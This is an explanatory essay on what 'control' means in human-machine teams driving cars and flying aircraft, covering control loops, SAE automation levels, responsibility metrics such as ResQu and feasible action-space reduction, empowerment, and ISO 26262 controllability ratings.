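# The Meaning of Control When People and Machines Share a Car or an Aircraft

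## Background: how people and machines share the running of a vehicle

People and machines share the running of many modern cars and almost every airliner. On a motorway, a driver may let the car hold its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead while she watches the road. In cruise, an airline crew selects an altitude and a course, and an autopilot holds them. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers ask who controls such a vehicle, and they often misunderstand one another because "control" has several meanings. It can mean that someone's actions change what the vehicle does, or that someone is able to keep people from being hurt.

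Researchers use the term "human-machine team" for people and automated systems that carry out a task together, such as driving or flying. Some researchers define it more strictly. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a NASA paper on electric aircraft that take off vertically, requires that the members depend on one another's work and that the machine have more freedom to act and decide than current systems do. Under this definition, a car that keeps itself in its lane is still a tool, though the broader definition would count its automation and its driver as a team.

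### The control loop

Engineering and psychology share a basic idea of control. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, describe it as sensing changes in the surroundings and responding to them to reach a goal. This process is a loop in which a controller senses the situation, decides what to do, acts, and observes the result, which becomes the starting point for the next round.

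Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at the driver's chosen distance from the vehicle ahead. A sensor measures the gap and a computer compares it with the chosen distance. If the gap is too short, the computer cuts the power or applies the brakes, and the sensor measures again. A driver steering through a bend follows the same loop with her eyes and hands. She sees the car drifting from the middle of the lane, turns the wheel, and checks whether the drift has shrunk.

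Suppose an aircraft's autopilot is set to hold 35,000 feet and the aircraft sinks to 34,900. A pressure sensor detects the drop, the autopilot's computer calculates how far to raise the nose, and motors move the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail. The next readings show the aircraft climbing, and the computer eases the elevator back as the aircraft nears 35,000 feet. Without those readings, the aircraft would climb past that altitude.

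A person can do some steps of a loop while a machine does others. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, describe a four-step version (observe, orient, decide, act) that analysts use to gauge how autonomous a machine is. The more steps the machine can do without people, the more autonomous it is. But the degree can differ from step to step, and from one function of the same machine to another, which is partly why Firlej and Taeihagh find "autonomy" too vague to regulate. With adaptive cruise control, for example, the machine does all the sensing and braking, but the driver chooses the gap to the car ahead.

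### Three layers of the task

Driving consists of three loops, one inside another, that run at different speeds. Merat and colleagues describe them using a scheme that John Michon published in 1985. In the outermost, or strategic, loop, the driver chooses a destination and a route over minutes or hours. In the middle, or tactical, loop, she chooses manoeuvres, such as changing lane or crossing a junction, over seconds or minutes. In the innermost, or operational, loop, she moves the wheel and pedals over fractions of a second. The loops depend on one another. For example, a driver who decides to leave at the next exit has to change lane, and to do that she has to turn the wheel.

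Flying has the same structure. A crew plans a route, decides to go around a storm, and either moves the stick or leaves that to the autopilot.

A person may make decisions in one layer but not in another. Someone who orders a driverless taxi picks the destination but does no driving. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), by the standards bodies ISO and SAE International, uses the layers to define driving automation. Its "dynamic driving task" covers the two inner layers: steering, speed, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task excludes the choice of when and where to travel.

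A pilot can move the stick and still be outside the innermost control loop. According to Neogi and colleagues, every electric vertical take-off aircraft now being designed has an indirect flight control system. In one of the control schemes they describe, the pilot commands a rate of climb and a rate of turn, and computers work out what the rotors and control surfaces must do to produce them.

### Ways of dividing the work

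Under direct control, also called manual control, the person does the steering and sets the speed. The other arrangements bring the machine in.

Shared control means that person and machine act at the same time. In the haptic form ("haptic" refers to touch), both apply a turning force, or torque, to one steering wheel, and the wheel follows the sum of the two. If the driver pushes left harder than the automation pushes right, the car goes left, though less sharply than she intended. She also feels the automation through her hands. *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) sets out an alternative in which only the driver turns the steering wheel and a computer alters her command before it reaches the road wheels. In symbols:

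u = g(x, u_D, r_A)

Here u_D is the steering angle that the driver commands, x is the state of the vehicle, r_A is the path the automation aims for, and u is the angle that the road wheels receive. If u always equals u_D, the driver is driving manually. If u does not depend on u_D, turning the steering wheel has no effect and the car is driving itself. Between these extremes, the more u depends on u_D, the more authority the driver has. Formal measures of influence are meant to capture a similar idea.

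In traded control, the person and the machine take turns controlling the vehicle. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, built a traded and a haptic version in a driving simulator. Twenty-four drivers steered a car at a fixed 50 km/h past slower traffic on a two-way road. In every automated run, the automation failed without warning and followed a path into a motorcyclist unless the driver stepped in. How each version felt depended heavily on small design choices. Under haptic shared control, the driver had to steer against the automation's torque. Under traded control, a torque above 0.2 newton-metres, a very light push, cut the automation's authority to zero. Once the driver's torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second, the automation's torque built up again gradually. George and colleagues deliberately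 kept both versions simple, without the spoken or other audible warnings that a more advanced design might include.

A handover is the transfer of the task between person and machine. An override is an action by one team member that cancels or replaces another's action, as the driver's push did in the traded version. Authority is what the design or the rules permit each member to command or override.

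Supervision means watching an automated system to step in when it fails or reaches its limits. A driver supervises adaptive cruise control when she notices that it is letting the car get too close to the vehicle ahead in a curve, and brakes. She may not have touched the pedals for many minutes before that, although she has been steering the whole time.

In aircraft, the line between help and supervision can be hard to draw. Some electric vertical take-off aircraft proved difficult to control when shifting from wing lift to rotor lift, and researchers proposed an automated hover mode. Neogi and colleagues list several ways to build it. The mode might engage automatically below a certain ground speed, control the rate at which the aircraft slows, or slow it all the way to the hover point. Some of these designs would require the pilot to check displays frequently and could weaken her understanding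 of what the aircraft is doing. Neogi and colleagues see a risk of mismatch between authority and responsibility, in which one agent is permitted to perform an action and another is responsible for the outcome.

The word "loop" also supplies the usual shorthand for how engaged a person is. An early use of "out of the loop" occurs in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, with no definition attached. The definitions that Merat and colleagues agreed in a working group of researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan rest on physical control and on monitoring, meaning attention to the driving situation and an understanding of how it is likely to develop:

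- A driver is *in the loop* when she is in physical control and monitoring.
- She is *on the loop* when the automation has physical control and she is monitoring.
- She is *out of the loop* when she is not monitoring, whether or not her hands are on the wheel.

A driver who steers an ordinary car while reading her phone is out of the loop. Merat and colleagues treat being in the loop and being out of it as points on a continuum. For example, a driver who feels the automation's steering through the wheel stays partly in the loop.

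### The SAE levels, and how aircraft differ

Regulators, carmakers and journalists commonly describe driving automation by six levels, which come from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), technically the same text as the ISO document. Understanding the levels requires two terms. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the maker designed a feature. The fallback is what happens when the automation can no longer do its task. Either someone takes over the driving, or the person or the machine brings the car to a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, which the standard calls a minimal risk condition.

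| Level | Who steers and sets speed | Who watches and responds | Who is the fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
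| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Any road and weather a typical driver could manage |

At Level 3, the machine takes over the job of watching the road from the person. When a Level 3 feature for traffic jams reaches a crash scene, it issues a "request to intervene", keeps driving for at least several seconds, and relies on the person to take over. At Level 4, the machine also provides the fallback when something goes wrong. If a Level 4 car breaks down in a city centre, it can switch on its hazard lights, pull over, park and call for help, and the people inside are passengers. Most systems on sale are at Level 2, according to George and colleagues.

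A level records the division of roles that the manufacturer intends, not what anyone actually does, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could establish a feature's level conclusively. Someone who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still, by definition, its "fallback-ready user". A prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. The scale also leaves out systems that act only for a moment, so a car whose only automation is automatic emergency braking is at Level 0, although it can brake when its driver does not.

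The levels do not apply to aircraft, where the work is divided differently. A basic autopilot holds the height, heading or speed that the pilot selects. The crew still watches and serves as the fallback, much as a driver does at Level 2. A flight management system works on the outermost layer. It stores the flight plan, calculates the path and speeds for each leg, and passes them to the autopilot as targets. Automation can therefore fly an airliner along most of its route and do the kind of planning that SAE International leaves out of the driving task, while two pilots remain in charge of the flight.

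American certification rules reflect that arrangement. Neogi and colleagues explain that the rules for large aeroplanes require equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene, and are based throughout on the assumption that the aircraft is a tool for which the pilot is responsible. They have no equivalent of the person in the driver's seat of a car with its Level 4 system engaged, whom SAE International classes as a passenger.

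### Why "control" is ambiguous

The SAE International standard that defines the levels of driving automation almost never uses the word "control" for what a driver or a machine has. SAE strongly discourages this usage and warns that saying a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that she has lost all authority over the car. The standard reserves the word for two engineering functions, regulating a vehicle's sideways motion and regulating its lengthwise motion.

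SAE International refers its readers to Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina. In *Controlling Humans and Machines*, an essay on automated weapons that draws on his earlier work on cars, Smith (2016) points out that people understand the word "control" very differently. When told that a computer controls a car, an engineer may picture sensors and motors in a real-time loop. A lawyer may think of a person granting authority to a machine, as an employer grants it to an agent. Members of the public may imagine a runaway car.

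Smith distinguishes control that checks from control that commandeers. A speed limiter checks a driver, who still decides where to go and how fast, up to a ceiling. A system that takes over the steering and ignores the driver commandeers the car. Commandeering implies total authority but checking does not, so two parties can check the same action at once, each with a veto. Smith observes that cars generally lack speed limiters and locks that stop a drunk driver from starting the engine, though both could save many lives. He sees this as part of a habit of ranking a driver's freedom above other people's safety. In some designs, the driver and the automation already check each other, with the driver supervising the automation while it monitors whether she is alert.

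Smith also distinguishes the ability to control from the exercise of control. A driver whose hands rest in her lap while the car keeps its lane can steer but is not steering. Whether she controls the car depends on which sense the speaker means, and the law is not uniform on this point. A change to one road-traffic treaty suggests that a driver who can override or switch off a system still counts as able to control her vehicle. In company law, the US securities regulator adopted a definition of control based on having power, whether or not anyone uses it.

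People can also exercise control without thinking. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation at talks on autonomous weapons. The delegation argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little judgment if she reflexively pressed a button to approve each strike the machine recommended. The US Department of Defense had chosen "judgment" over "control" in its own policy.

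Smith asks anyone who uses the word "control" to first describe the whole arrangement: its goals, inputs, processes and outputs, and the authority of each person and computer in it. He does not propose a better definition of the word. He adds that even a complete description of who controls what may not settle whether the system as a whole is under control.

### Two definitions

Two definitions of control correspond roughly to the two halves of Smith's remark. Under *control as influence*, an agent controls a vehicle to the extent that its actions change what the vehicle does. Under *control as harm avoidance*, an agent or a team controls a vehicle to the extent that it can keep people from being hurt.

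An observer could judge both kinds of control in the simulator runs with the motorcyclist. To judge the driver's control as influence, the observer would compare the path the car took with the path it would have taken if she had steered differently or not at all. To judge control as harm avoidance, the observer would ask whether the driver, alone or with the automation, could still miss the motorcyclist in the time and space available. Both kinds come in degrees, and a person or a machine can have either.

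The related word "controllability" has two technical meanings. In the car safety standard ISO 26262, it means the ability of the people involved to avoid a specified harm by reacting in time. In control theory, the mathematics of feedback loops, it means the ability to move a system from one state to another.

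## Control as causal influence

Control theory gained an exact account of influence in about 1960, when the engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced a property he called controllability. A system is controllable if some permitted series of inputs can bring it from any state to any other state in a finite time. The state is the set of numbers that describe the system at one moment. For a car on a straight road, these are its position and speed, and the input is the push from the engine and the brakes. A driver can bring the car to any point on the road at any speed by applying forward and backward pushes in the right order.

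For systems that obey linear equations there is a simple test. Write the motion as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x is the state, u is the input, A describes how the system moves when u is zero, and B describes where the input enters. With one input and a state of n numbers, the system is controllable exactly when none of the n columns B, AB, A²B and so on is a combination of the others. For the car, B is (0, 1), because the push changes speed directly, and AB is (1, 0), because speed changes position. Neither is a multiple of the other, so the car is controllable. If two identical cars receive the same accelerator signal, any command changes both speeds by the same amount. No command can alter the difference between the speeds, so the pair is not controllable.

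Whether a vehicle is controllable depends on which inputs are permitted. If a car's engine fails, the brakes can still stop the car but cannot bring it back to a point it has passed. Controllability also depends on whose inputs are counted. In the steering scheme where a computer alters the driver's command before it reaches the road wheels, the car may be controllable by the computer even though turning the steering wheel has no effect. The test also does not account for skill, so an aircraft can pass even if flying it by hand would take faster reactions than any pilot has.

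### Steering, wanting and intervening

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a definition with much the same core in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will. A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. The definition covers only normal states, so a driver controls her car even though she cannot make it fly. It also requires A to want something, which Kalman's mathematics does not. A gust of wind can push a car into the next lane, but it does not control the car because it has no preference about where the car ends up. An autopilot has no wishes in the ordinary sense either, but the altitude that the crew selects can stand in for one.

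Frank Flemisch and colleagues applied a similar idea to shared driving in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (2012). In their account, controlling a situation means influencing it so that it develops, or stays, the way the controlling party prefers. A driver and an automated system can each have some control at the same time, and they may steer the situation toward different outcomes. The researchers distinguish control from ability, authority and responsibility, and they want designers to keep the four consistent.

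ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), a technical specification on automated AI systems, defines control as purposeful action on or in a process to meet specified objectives. It calls an AI system controllable if a controller (an authorised person or another external agent) can intervene in its functioning. This requires less than the ability to steer. For example, a driverless shuttle with only a stop button allows intervention, but nobody could use the button to direct it to a chosen street.

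These definitions help to decide whether someone has control. They are less useful for determining how much a driver and a machine each affect a car they control together.

### ResQu: the person's share of the uncertainty

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed measuring a person's causal responsibility, meaning her actual contribution to what happens, as a number between 0 and 1. They distinguish it from her duties and from moral and legal responsibility.

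The measure relies on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an event that happens with probability p, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, because there is nothing to be uncertain about. The person's share is then

Resp(Z) = H(Z | machine) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the whole system finally carries out. H(Z) is the uncertainty about that action for someone who knows nothing about the particular case. H(Z | machine) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows everything the machine sensed, inferred and chose. If the machine's variables determine the action, no uncertainty remains and the person's share is 0. If they give no information about it, all the uncertainty remains and the person's share is 1.

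Take a machine that chooses between braking and not braking with equal probability, and a person who reverses its choice at random in 10% of cases. Overall the car still brakes half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the machine's choice will predict the outcome correctly nine times in ten. The entropy that remains is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits. Dividing by 1 gives a share of 0.47. The same calculation for other rates of reversal gives:

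| How often the person reverses the machine | Person's share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% of cases | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| Always | 0 |

In the last row, even though a person who reverses every one of the machine's choices changes what the car does each time, they score zero because an observer who knows the machine's choice can predict the outcome perfectly. The formula measures how unpredictable the person makes the outcome, which differs from influence, though the two usually go together.

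The share also depends on how often the event occurs. If the machine calls for braking at only 1 in 100 moments, which is closer to how an emergency braking system operates, and the person again reverses 1% of its choices, her share rises from 0.08 to 0.58, because half of all the braking now comes from her. The shares of two parties do not have to add up to 1. In the 10% example, someone who knows whether the person reversed the machine, but not what the machine chose, is still completely uncertain about the outcome. By the same formula, the machine's share would be 1 and the total would be 1.47. Douer and Meyer define the score for the person only. They also assume no noise inside the system, so that all the leftover uncertainty comes from her. If the brakes failed at random, their failures would count as her contribution.

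Their main application is an automated weapon that classifies each object it detects as a target or a non-target. As with a warning system in a car or a cockpit, the machine classifies and a human operator decides. She can always overrule it. She and the machine use different evidence, such as an optical and an electromagnetic signature, and each has some skill in telling targets from non-targets. This skill is measured by d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the average evidence for a target and the average evidence for a non-target, in standard deviations. The model assumes that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is. She therefore requires less evidence of her own to engage an object when the machine flags it as a target, and more when the machine flags it as a non-target.

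Douer and Meyer found that the operator's share falls quickly as the machine improves. Her share is close to 100% when the machine has less than a third of her skill, below 20% when it has more than double, and close to 0% when it has more than triple. When the two are equally skilled, her share is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine's output adds little to what she can see herself.

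A person can make the final decision in every case and still have little influence on what happens. If the machine is usually right where she would be wrong, she does best to follow it, and her decisions then repeat its output. Her measured influence is the same whether she must approve each engagement or engagements proceed unless she stops them, since the same information flows in both designs. This result holds only because the model leaves out time. A driver who has two seconds to object is in a very different position from one whose car must wait for her decision, so the result can't be applied to driving without more work.

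The operator's share of causal influence rises when she and the machine's designers disagree about values. An operator who fears false alarms far more or far less than the designers did has reason to discount the machine's advice. When the machine was three times as skilled as the operator, her share was under 10% if their thresholds were similar and 40–50% if the thresholds differed more than tenfold.

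Douer and Meyer conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because it does not guarantee that the human has much effect. They treat some causal contribution by the human as a precondition of meaningful human control and offer the score as another tool for comparing designs. They assume that people and machines have fixed abilities, so their model does not cover a driver who is learning the system or growing tired.

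The score is also an average over many possible events, so it cannot be used to determine who caused a particular crash. Douer and Meyer describe an older approach for that purpose, which assigns an agent a responsibility of 1/(N + 1). N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to what others did, that would have made the agent's action decisive. If a driver and an automatic system brake at the same instant and either would have been enough, one change (the machine does not brake) makes the driver's action decisive, and her responsibility is 1/2. If she alone brakes, N is 0 and her responsibility is 1. Douer and Meyer consider this approach of limited use to designers, who need to know what a person will contribute across future events.

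### Predicted, measured and felt influence

The model assumes rational operators, which real people are not. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students act as quality inspectors for an imaginary factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights overlapped, so height alone could not show for certain whether an item was defective. A red or green square showed how an automated classifier had labeled the item. Students gained one point for each correct decision, lost one point for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

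Douer and Meyer changed the overlap to make the task hard for half of the students and easier for the others. Every student worked with two classifiers, one that was right 87% of the time and one that was right 69%. The researchers then applied the ResQu formula to the decisions the students made, and asked the students how much they had contributed.

| Student's own accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
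|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model predicted the order correctly. Students contributed less when the classifier was better and more when they were better themselves. The large error is in the second row, where students with poor information had an excellent classifier and should have left nearly every decision to it. They overrated their own ability and kept deciding for themselves.

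The students' sense of their contribution followed the same pattern as the measured shares, and they judged another person in the same position much as they judged themselves. But in the statistical analysis, their opinion of how good the classifier was explained more of their felt contribution than their measured contribution did. A driver who believes that her car's automation is excellent may therefore feel less involved than she is. This extension to driving is tentative, because the students were judging rectangles for up to 30 seconds each, with no risk of injury.

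### Feasible action-space reduction

ResQu suits decisions with a few distinct outcomes. Traffic is harder to fit into it, because everyone on the road is always doing something, and standing still in a lane is as much an action as driving off. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, therefore start from a different effect, the way one road user takes away another's safe options. In simplified form, the influence of road user i on road user j is

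FeAR = (n_expected − n_actual) / n_expected

Here n_actual is the number of moves that j could make without a collision, given what i actually does, and n_expected is the number j could have made if i had done what people would normally expect. The full formula adds a tiny amount to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and limits the result to the range from −1 to 1.

Suppose a car ought to wait at a crossing, which would leave a pedestrian 40 safe ways to move in the next moment. If the car cuts in front of her instead and leaves her only 10, the score is (40 − 10)/40, or 0.75. The score is 0 if the car waits, and −0.25 if it backs away and leaves her 50. George and colleagues call an action with a positive score assertive and one with a negative score courteous. A score of 1 means the other party has no safe move left.

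The score depends heavily on the expected move, which George and colleagues call the *move de rigueur*. If the car has a green light and everyone expects it to drive on, driving on becomes the baseline, and the same manoeuvre scores 0. They show this effect with two vehicles in a single lane, on a grid where each can stay put or move up to four cells. The rear vehicle moves one cell forward and leaves the front vehicle five safe moves. If both were expected to stand still, the front vehicle would have had six, so the rear vehicle scores 0.17 and counts as assertive. If both were expected to move two cells forward, the front vehicle would have had only four, so the same one-cell move scores −0.25 and counts as courteous.

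A measure of influence that includes a norm can be disputed whenever the norm can. George and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to specify an expected move for every situation, and they require that no collision would follow if everyone made the expected move. But the norm also provides a baseline, which is needed to describe what a driver's action changed because "doing nothing" is not an option in traffic.

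In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) measured a volume instead of counting moves. Each road user can accelerate in any direction up to some limit, and the formula compares the volumes of accelerations that avoid a collision. In one case, a robot turns across the path of a pedestrian, who slows down to let it through. Compared with both keeping their speed and direction, the robot's turn removes 30% of her options, so the robot scores 0.3. Her slowing gives the robot about 10% more options, so she scores −0.1.

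Some results are counterintuitive. When two road users are on crossing paths, one can be courteous by speeding up, because it clears the crossing sooner. In George and colleagues' example, speeding up scores −0.2 and slowing down scores 0.1. They also analyse a rear-end collision in which the follower accelerates while the leader brakes lightly. The follower takes away half of the leader's options, and the leader takes away a fifth of the follower's. The formula treats the two vehicles' collisions separately, so it attributes the leader's crash equally to both and the follower's crash mostly to the follower. George and colleagues suggest that this could help divide repair costs, which may differ between the vehicles.

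The scores describe a whole vehicle's effect on others and do not divide that effect between the driver and the automation. One could adapt them to do so by treating what the automation would have done without the driver as the expected move, then asking how the driver's override changed a pedestrian's options.

### Influence by groups

The 2025 formula gives a plainly incomplete answer when two road users close in from opposite sides on a third, who has no safe move left. Each of the two scores 0 because neither changed anything by itself. If either had made the expected move, the other would still have blocked every option.

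George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, deal with this by replacing the actions of a whole group with expected moves at the same time. If two cars each block the same 30 of the pedestrian's 40 safe options, she has 10 left. Removing one car still leaves her with 10, so each car alone scores (10 − 10)/10, or 0. Removing both gives her 40, so the pair scores (40 − 10)/40, or 0.75. George and colleagues call this coupled influence. They call it solo influence when an agent restricts someone without help from others.

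Mediated influence is less obvious. Suppose car A blocks 30 of the pedestrian's 40 options, and car B blocks 20 of those same 30. Removing B changes nothing, so B scores 0. Removing A leaves the pedestrian with 20 options instead of 10, so A scores 0.5. Removing both leaves all 40, so the pair scores 0.75. B contributes to the restriction, but its effect appears only when A is removed.

For larger scenes, George and colleagues use a search procedure. It first sets aside every agent that gives the affected road user more options. It then tests the remaining agents alone, in pairs and in larger groups, and assigns those that restrict the user's options to a top tier. Agents that add to the top tier's effect go in a second tier, and so on. In a simulated scene where a robot crosses a stream of seven pedestrians, the robot restricts three of them according to the individual scores and all seven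 according to the group scores.

George and colleagues also simulated 250 cases of each of three kinds of traffic, with eight agents per case. Group effects were most common when the agents crossed aggressively and became rarer with distance. The agents moved on a grid under fixed policies and did not react to one another as people do, so the simulations show that such effects can occur, but not how common they are on real roads.

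### Empowerment

ResQu and feasible action-space reduction depend on what agents do. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures what an agent could do. It is the largest amount of information that an agent could send, through its actions, to what it will itself sense a moment later:

E = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

A is the agent's action and S is the state it senses afterwards. The maximum is taken over every way of assigning probabilities to the available actions. To calculate this maximum, one lists the actions, works out how likely each later state is after each action, and looks for the action probabilities that make the later state most informative about the action taken.

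If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. A driver whose only choice is whether to brake, in a car that always obeys, has 1 bit. If steering and braking could bring her to any of eight distinguishable positions in the next two seconds, she has 3 bits. If the car does the opposite of what she asks 10% of the time, choosing whether to brake gives her 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. On sheet ice, where every action leads to the same slide, she has 0 bits.

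A person can have high empowerment while exercising little influence. A driver who has a working brake but keeps her hands in her lap and never touches the pedal has at least 1 bit of empowerment and a ResQu share of 0. The rational weapon operator who can overrule an excellent machine has a full bit of empowerment and a ResQu share below 20%. Smith's distinction between the ability to control and the exercise of control thus has a fairly exact counterpart in information theory.

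Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a general measure of an agent's control over its surroundings, without shared vehicles in mind. They also proposed it as a motive for agents with no particular goal, which could seek out states with many options. Empowerment is not a fixed total divided among agents, so two people who each have a working emergency stop can each have a full bit. The measure counts only effects that the agent can sense. If a driver's swerve causes a crash behind her, out of sight and hearing, the crash does not add to her empowerment.

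### Random and harmful influence

All of these measures can give a high score to someone whose influence does no good. Suppose a machine decides correctly whether to brake 90% of the time, and three people each reverse 10% of its decisions. A careful supervisor reverses exactly the wrong ones, so the car always does the right thing. A second person reverses decisions at random, and the car is right 82% of the time. A saboteur reverses only correct decisions, and the car is right 80% of the time. If the machine decides to brake half the time, and each person reverses decisions to brake and not to brake equally often, all three people have a ResQu share of 0.47.

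Something similar happened to the students who had poor information and the accurate classifier. They had almost four times the influence that was optimal under the model, and their combined skill with the classifier, measured as d′, was 2.0, lower than the classifier's own 2.3. Douer and Meyer note that they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the red and green squares. A regulator who used the ResQu share as a target would have rated the students' arrangement above the optimal one.

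Empowerment has the same weakness in another form. If a driver has eight possible outcomes and her car prevents her from driving into a ditch, she has seven left, and her empowerment falls from 3 bits to about 2.8. Feasible action-space reduction handles this better because its sign distinguishes taking options away from giving them. But it treats all safe options as equally valuable, even though a pedestrian who loses 30 of her 40 safe options may not have wanted any of those 30.

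A defender of control as influence can accept much of this. Someone investigating why a car left the road has to count a reckless swerve as influence, so a measure that credited only good interventions would be useless to them. George and colleagues present their scores in roughly this way. They say that causal influence is only one condition for blame or praise, and that knowledge and motives need separate assessment. They suggest using high scores to pick out incidents in large traffic datasets for experts to examine.

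This reply works better for harmful influence than for random influence. The saboteur gets the outcome she wants, so she controls the car in both Dennett's sense and Flemisch's. The person who reverses choices at random does not steer the car towards anything, so under both definitions she has no more control than the gust of wind. ResQu does not distinguish between these cases because its formula does not include what the person wants. In Douer and Meyer's weapon model, the operator's values affect when she engages a target, but the score depends only on how predictable her decisions are. To capture Dennett's idea, a measure would have to compare each outcome with what the person was trying to bring about. This is feasible in an experiment where everyone is playing for points, but much harder on a road, where a driver may have no definite aim until she reaches for the brake.

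## Control as the ability to avoid harm

Car safety engineers define control around avoiding injury, an aim that nearly everyone on a road shares, even though drivers' other aims differ and change from moment to moment. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines controllability as the ability of the persons involved to avoid a specified harm or damage by reacting in time, possibly with help from external measures. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, explains that these persons can include passengers and people near the vehicle. A pedestrian who jumps clear of a car whose brakes have failed therefore adds to its controllability, even though she does not change the car's path.

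Controllability in this sense depends on the situation as much as on the vehicle. A driver who loses engine power in a car park can coast to a stop, but a driver who loses it while overtaking, with a lorry coming towards her, may have no safe option.

### From DRIVE to ISO 26262

In her doctoral thesis, *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, Monkhouse (2022) traces the definition to DRIVE, a group of European road-safety research projects of the early 1990s. The DRIVE researchers treated controllability as the link between a hazardous event, such as a steering fault at speed, and an accident. They rated it on five levels according to how likely the person in danger was to bring the situation under control. The levels ranged from "nuisance only", for events that had no chance of becoming an accident, to "uncontrollable", for events where nothing a person did could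 lead to a good outcome.

Almost any fault in a moving car could end in a death if enough else went wrong, so engineers who rated faults by their worst imaginable outcome would put nearly all of them in the top class. The scale let engineers tell faults apart by rating how likely people are to cope with them.

DRIVE's scale seemed to tie controllability directly to how carefully engineers had to build a system. The guidelines of MISRA, a British-based group that writes rules for vehicle software, and later ISO 26262 assess risk by combining controllability with the chance of being in the dangerous situation and the severity of the likely accident.

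Aerospace standards use similar ideas. The American military standard MIL-STD-882C classifies software by how far a person can intervene. Category I software has full control of a hazardous function, and nobody can intervene. Category IIb software displays information that an operator must act on immediately, and Category IV software has no safety-critical control function. DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, bases the level of care that software requires partly on the flight crew's ability to cope with a failure.

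### Severity, exposure and the credit given to drivers

ISO published the first edition of ISO 26262 in 2011 and the second in 2018. Engineers who follow it list the ways in which a system could malfunction and the situations in which each malfunction would be dangerous. They then rate each combination on three scales:

- *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
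- *Exposure* runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). It measures how likely the car is to be in the situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and leaves out how likely the malfunction is.
- *Controllability* runs from C0 (controllable in general) through C1 (simply controllable) and C2 (normally controllable) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). A higher number means less control.

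Together the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, gives a shortcut, which is to add the three numbers if none of them is zero. A sum of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero in any rating, requires only ordinary quality management. Monkhouse points out that engineers use "ASIL" early in a project to describe how risky an event is, and later to describe how rigorously they must design the parts that could cause it.

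NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, studied steer-by-wire, in which electronics replace the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. In one example, a car travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a country road moves sideways without a command from the driver and hits an oncoming vehicle head-on. The injuries could be fatal (S3), and drivers may well spend more than a tenth of their driving time in such conditions (E4). The analysts judged the event difficult or impossible to control (C3). The three ratings add up to 10, so the steering needs level D.

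Now suppose the fault moved the car more gently and the analysts could credit the driver with correcting it. Severity and exposure stay the same, but the level falls. The last column shows the incident rate, as reported by Schildbach, that a maker must stay below if it relies on a component's record in earlier vehicles.

| Controllability | Sum with S3 and E4 | Integrity level | Incident rate to stay below |
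|---|---|---|---|
| C3, difficult or uncontrollable | 10 | D | 1 per billion hours |
| C2, normally controllable | 9 | C | 10 per billion hours |
| C1, simply controllable | 8 | B | 100 per billion hours |

Each step up in the driver's assumed ability to prevent a crash allows the machine to fail ten times as often. In a simplified case where every fault ends in a crash, one fault per billion hours causes one crash per billion hours. If drivers instead prevent nine crashes out of ten, ten faults per billion hours cause the same number of crashes. The steps are less even for random hardware faults, where the target is 10 per billion hours at level D and 100 at both C and B.

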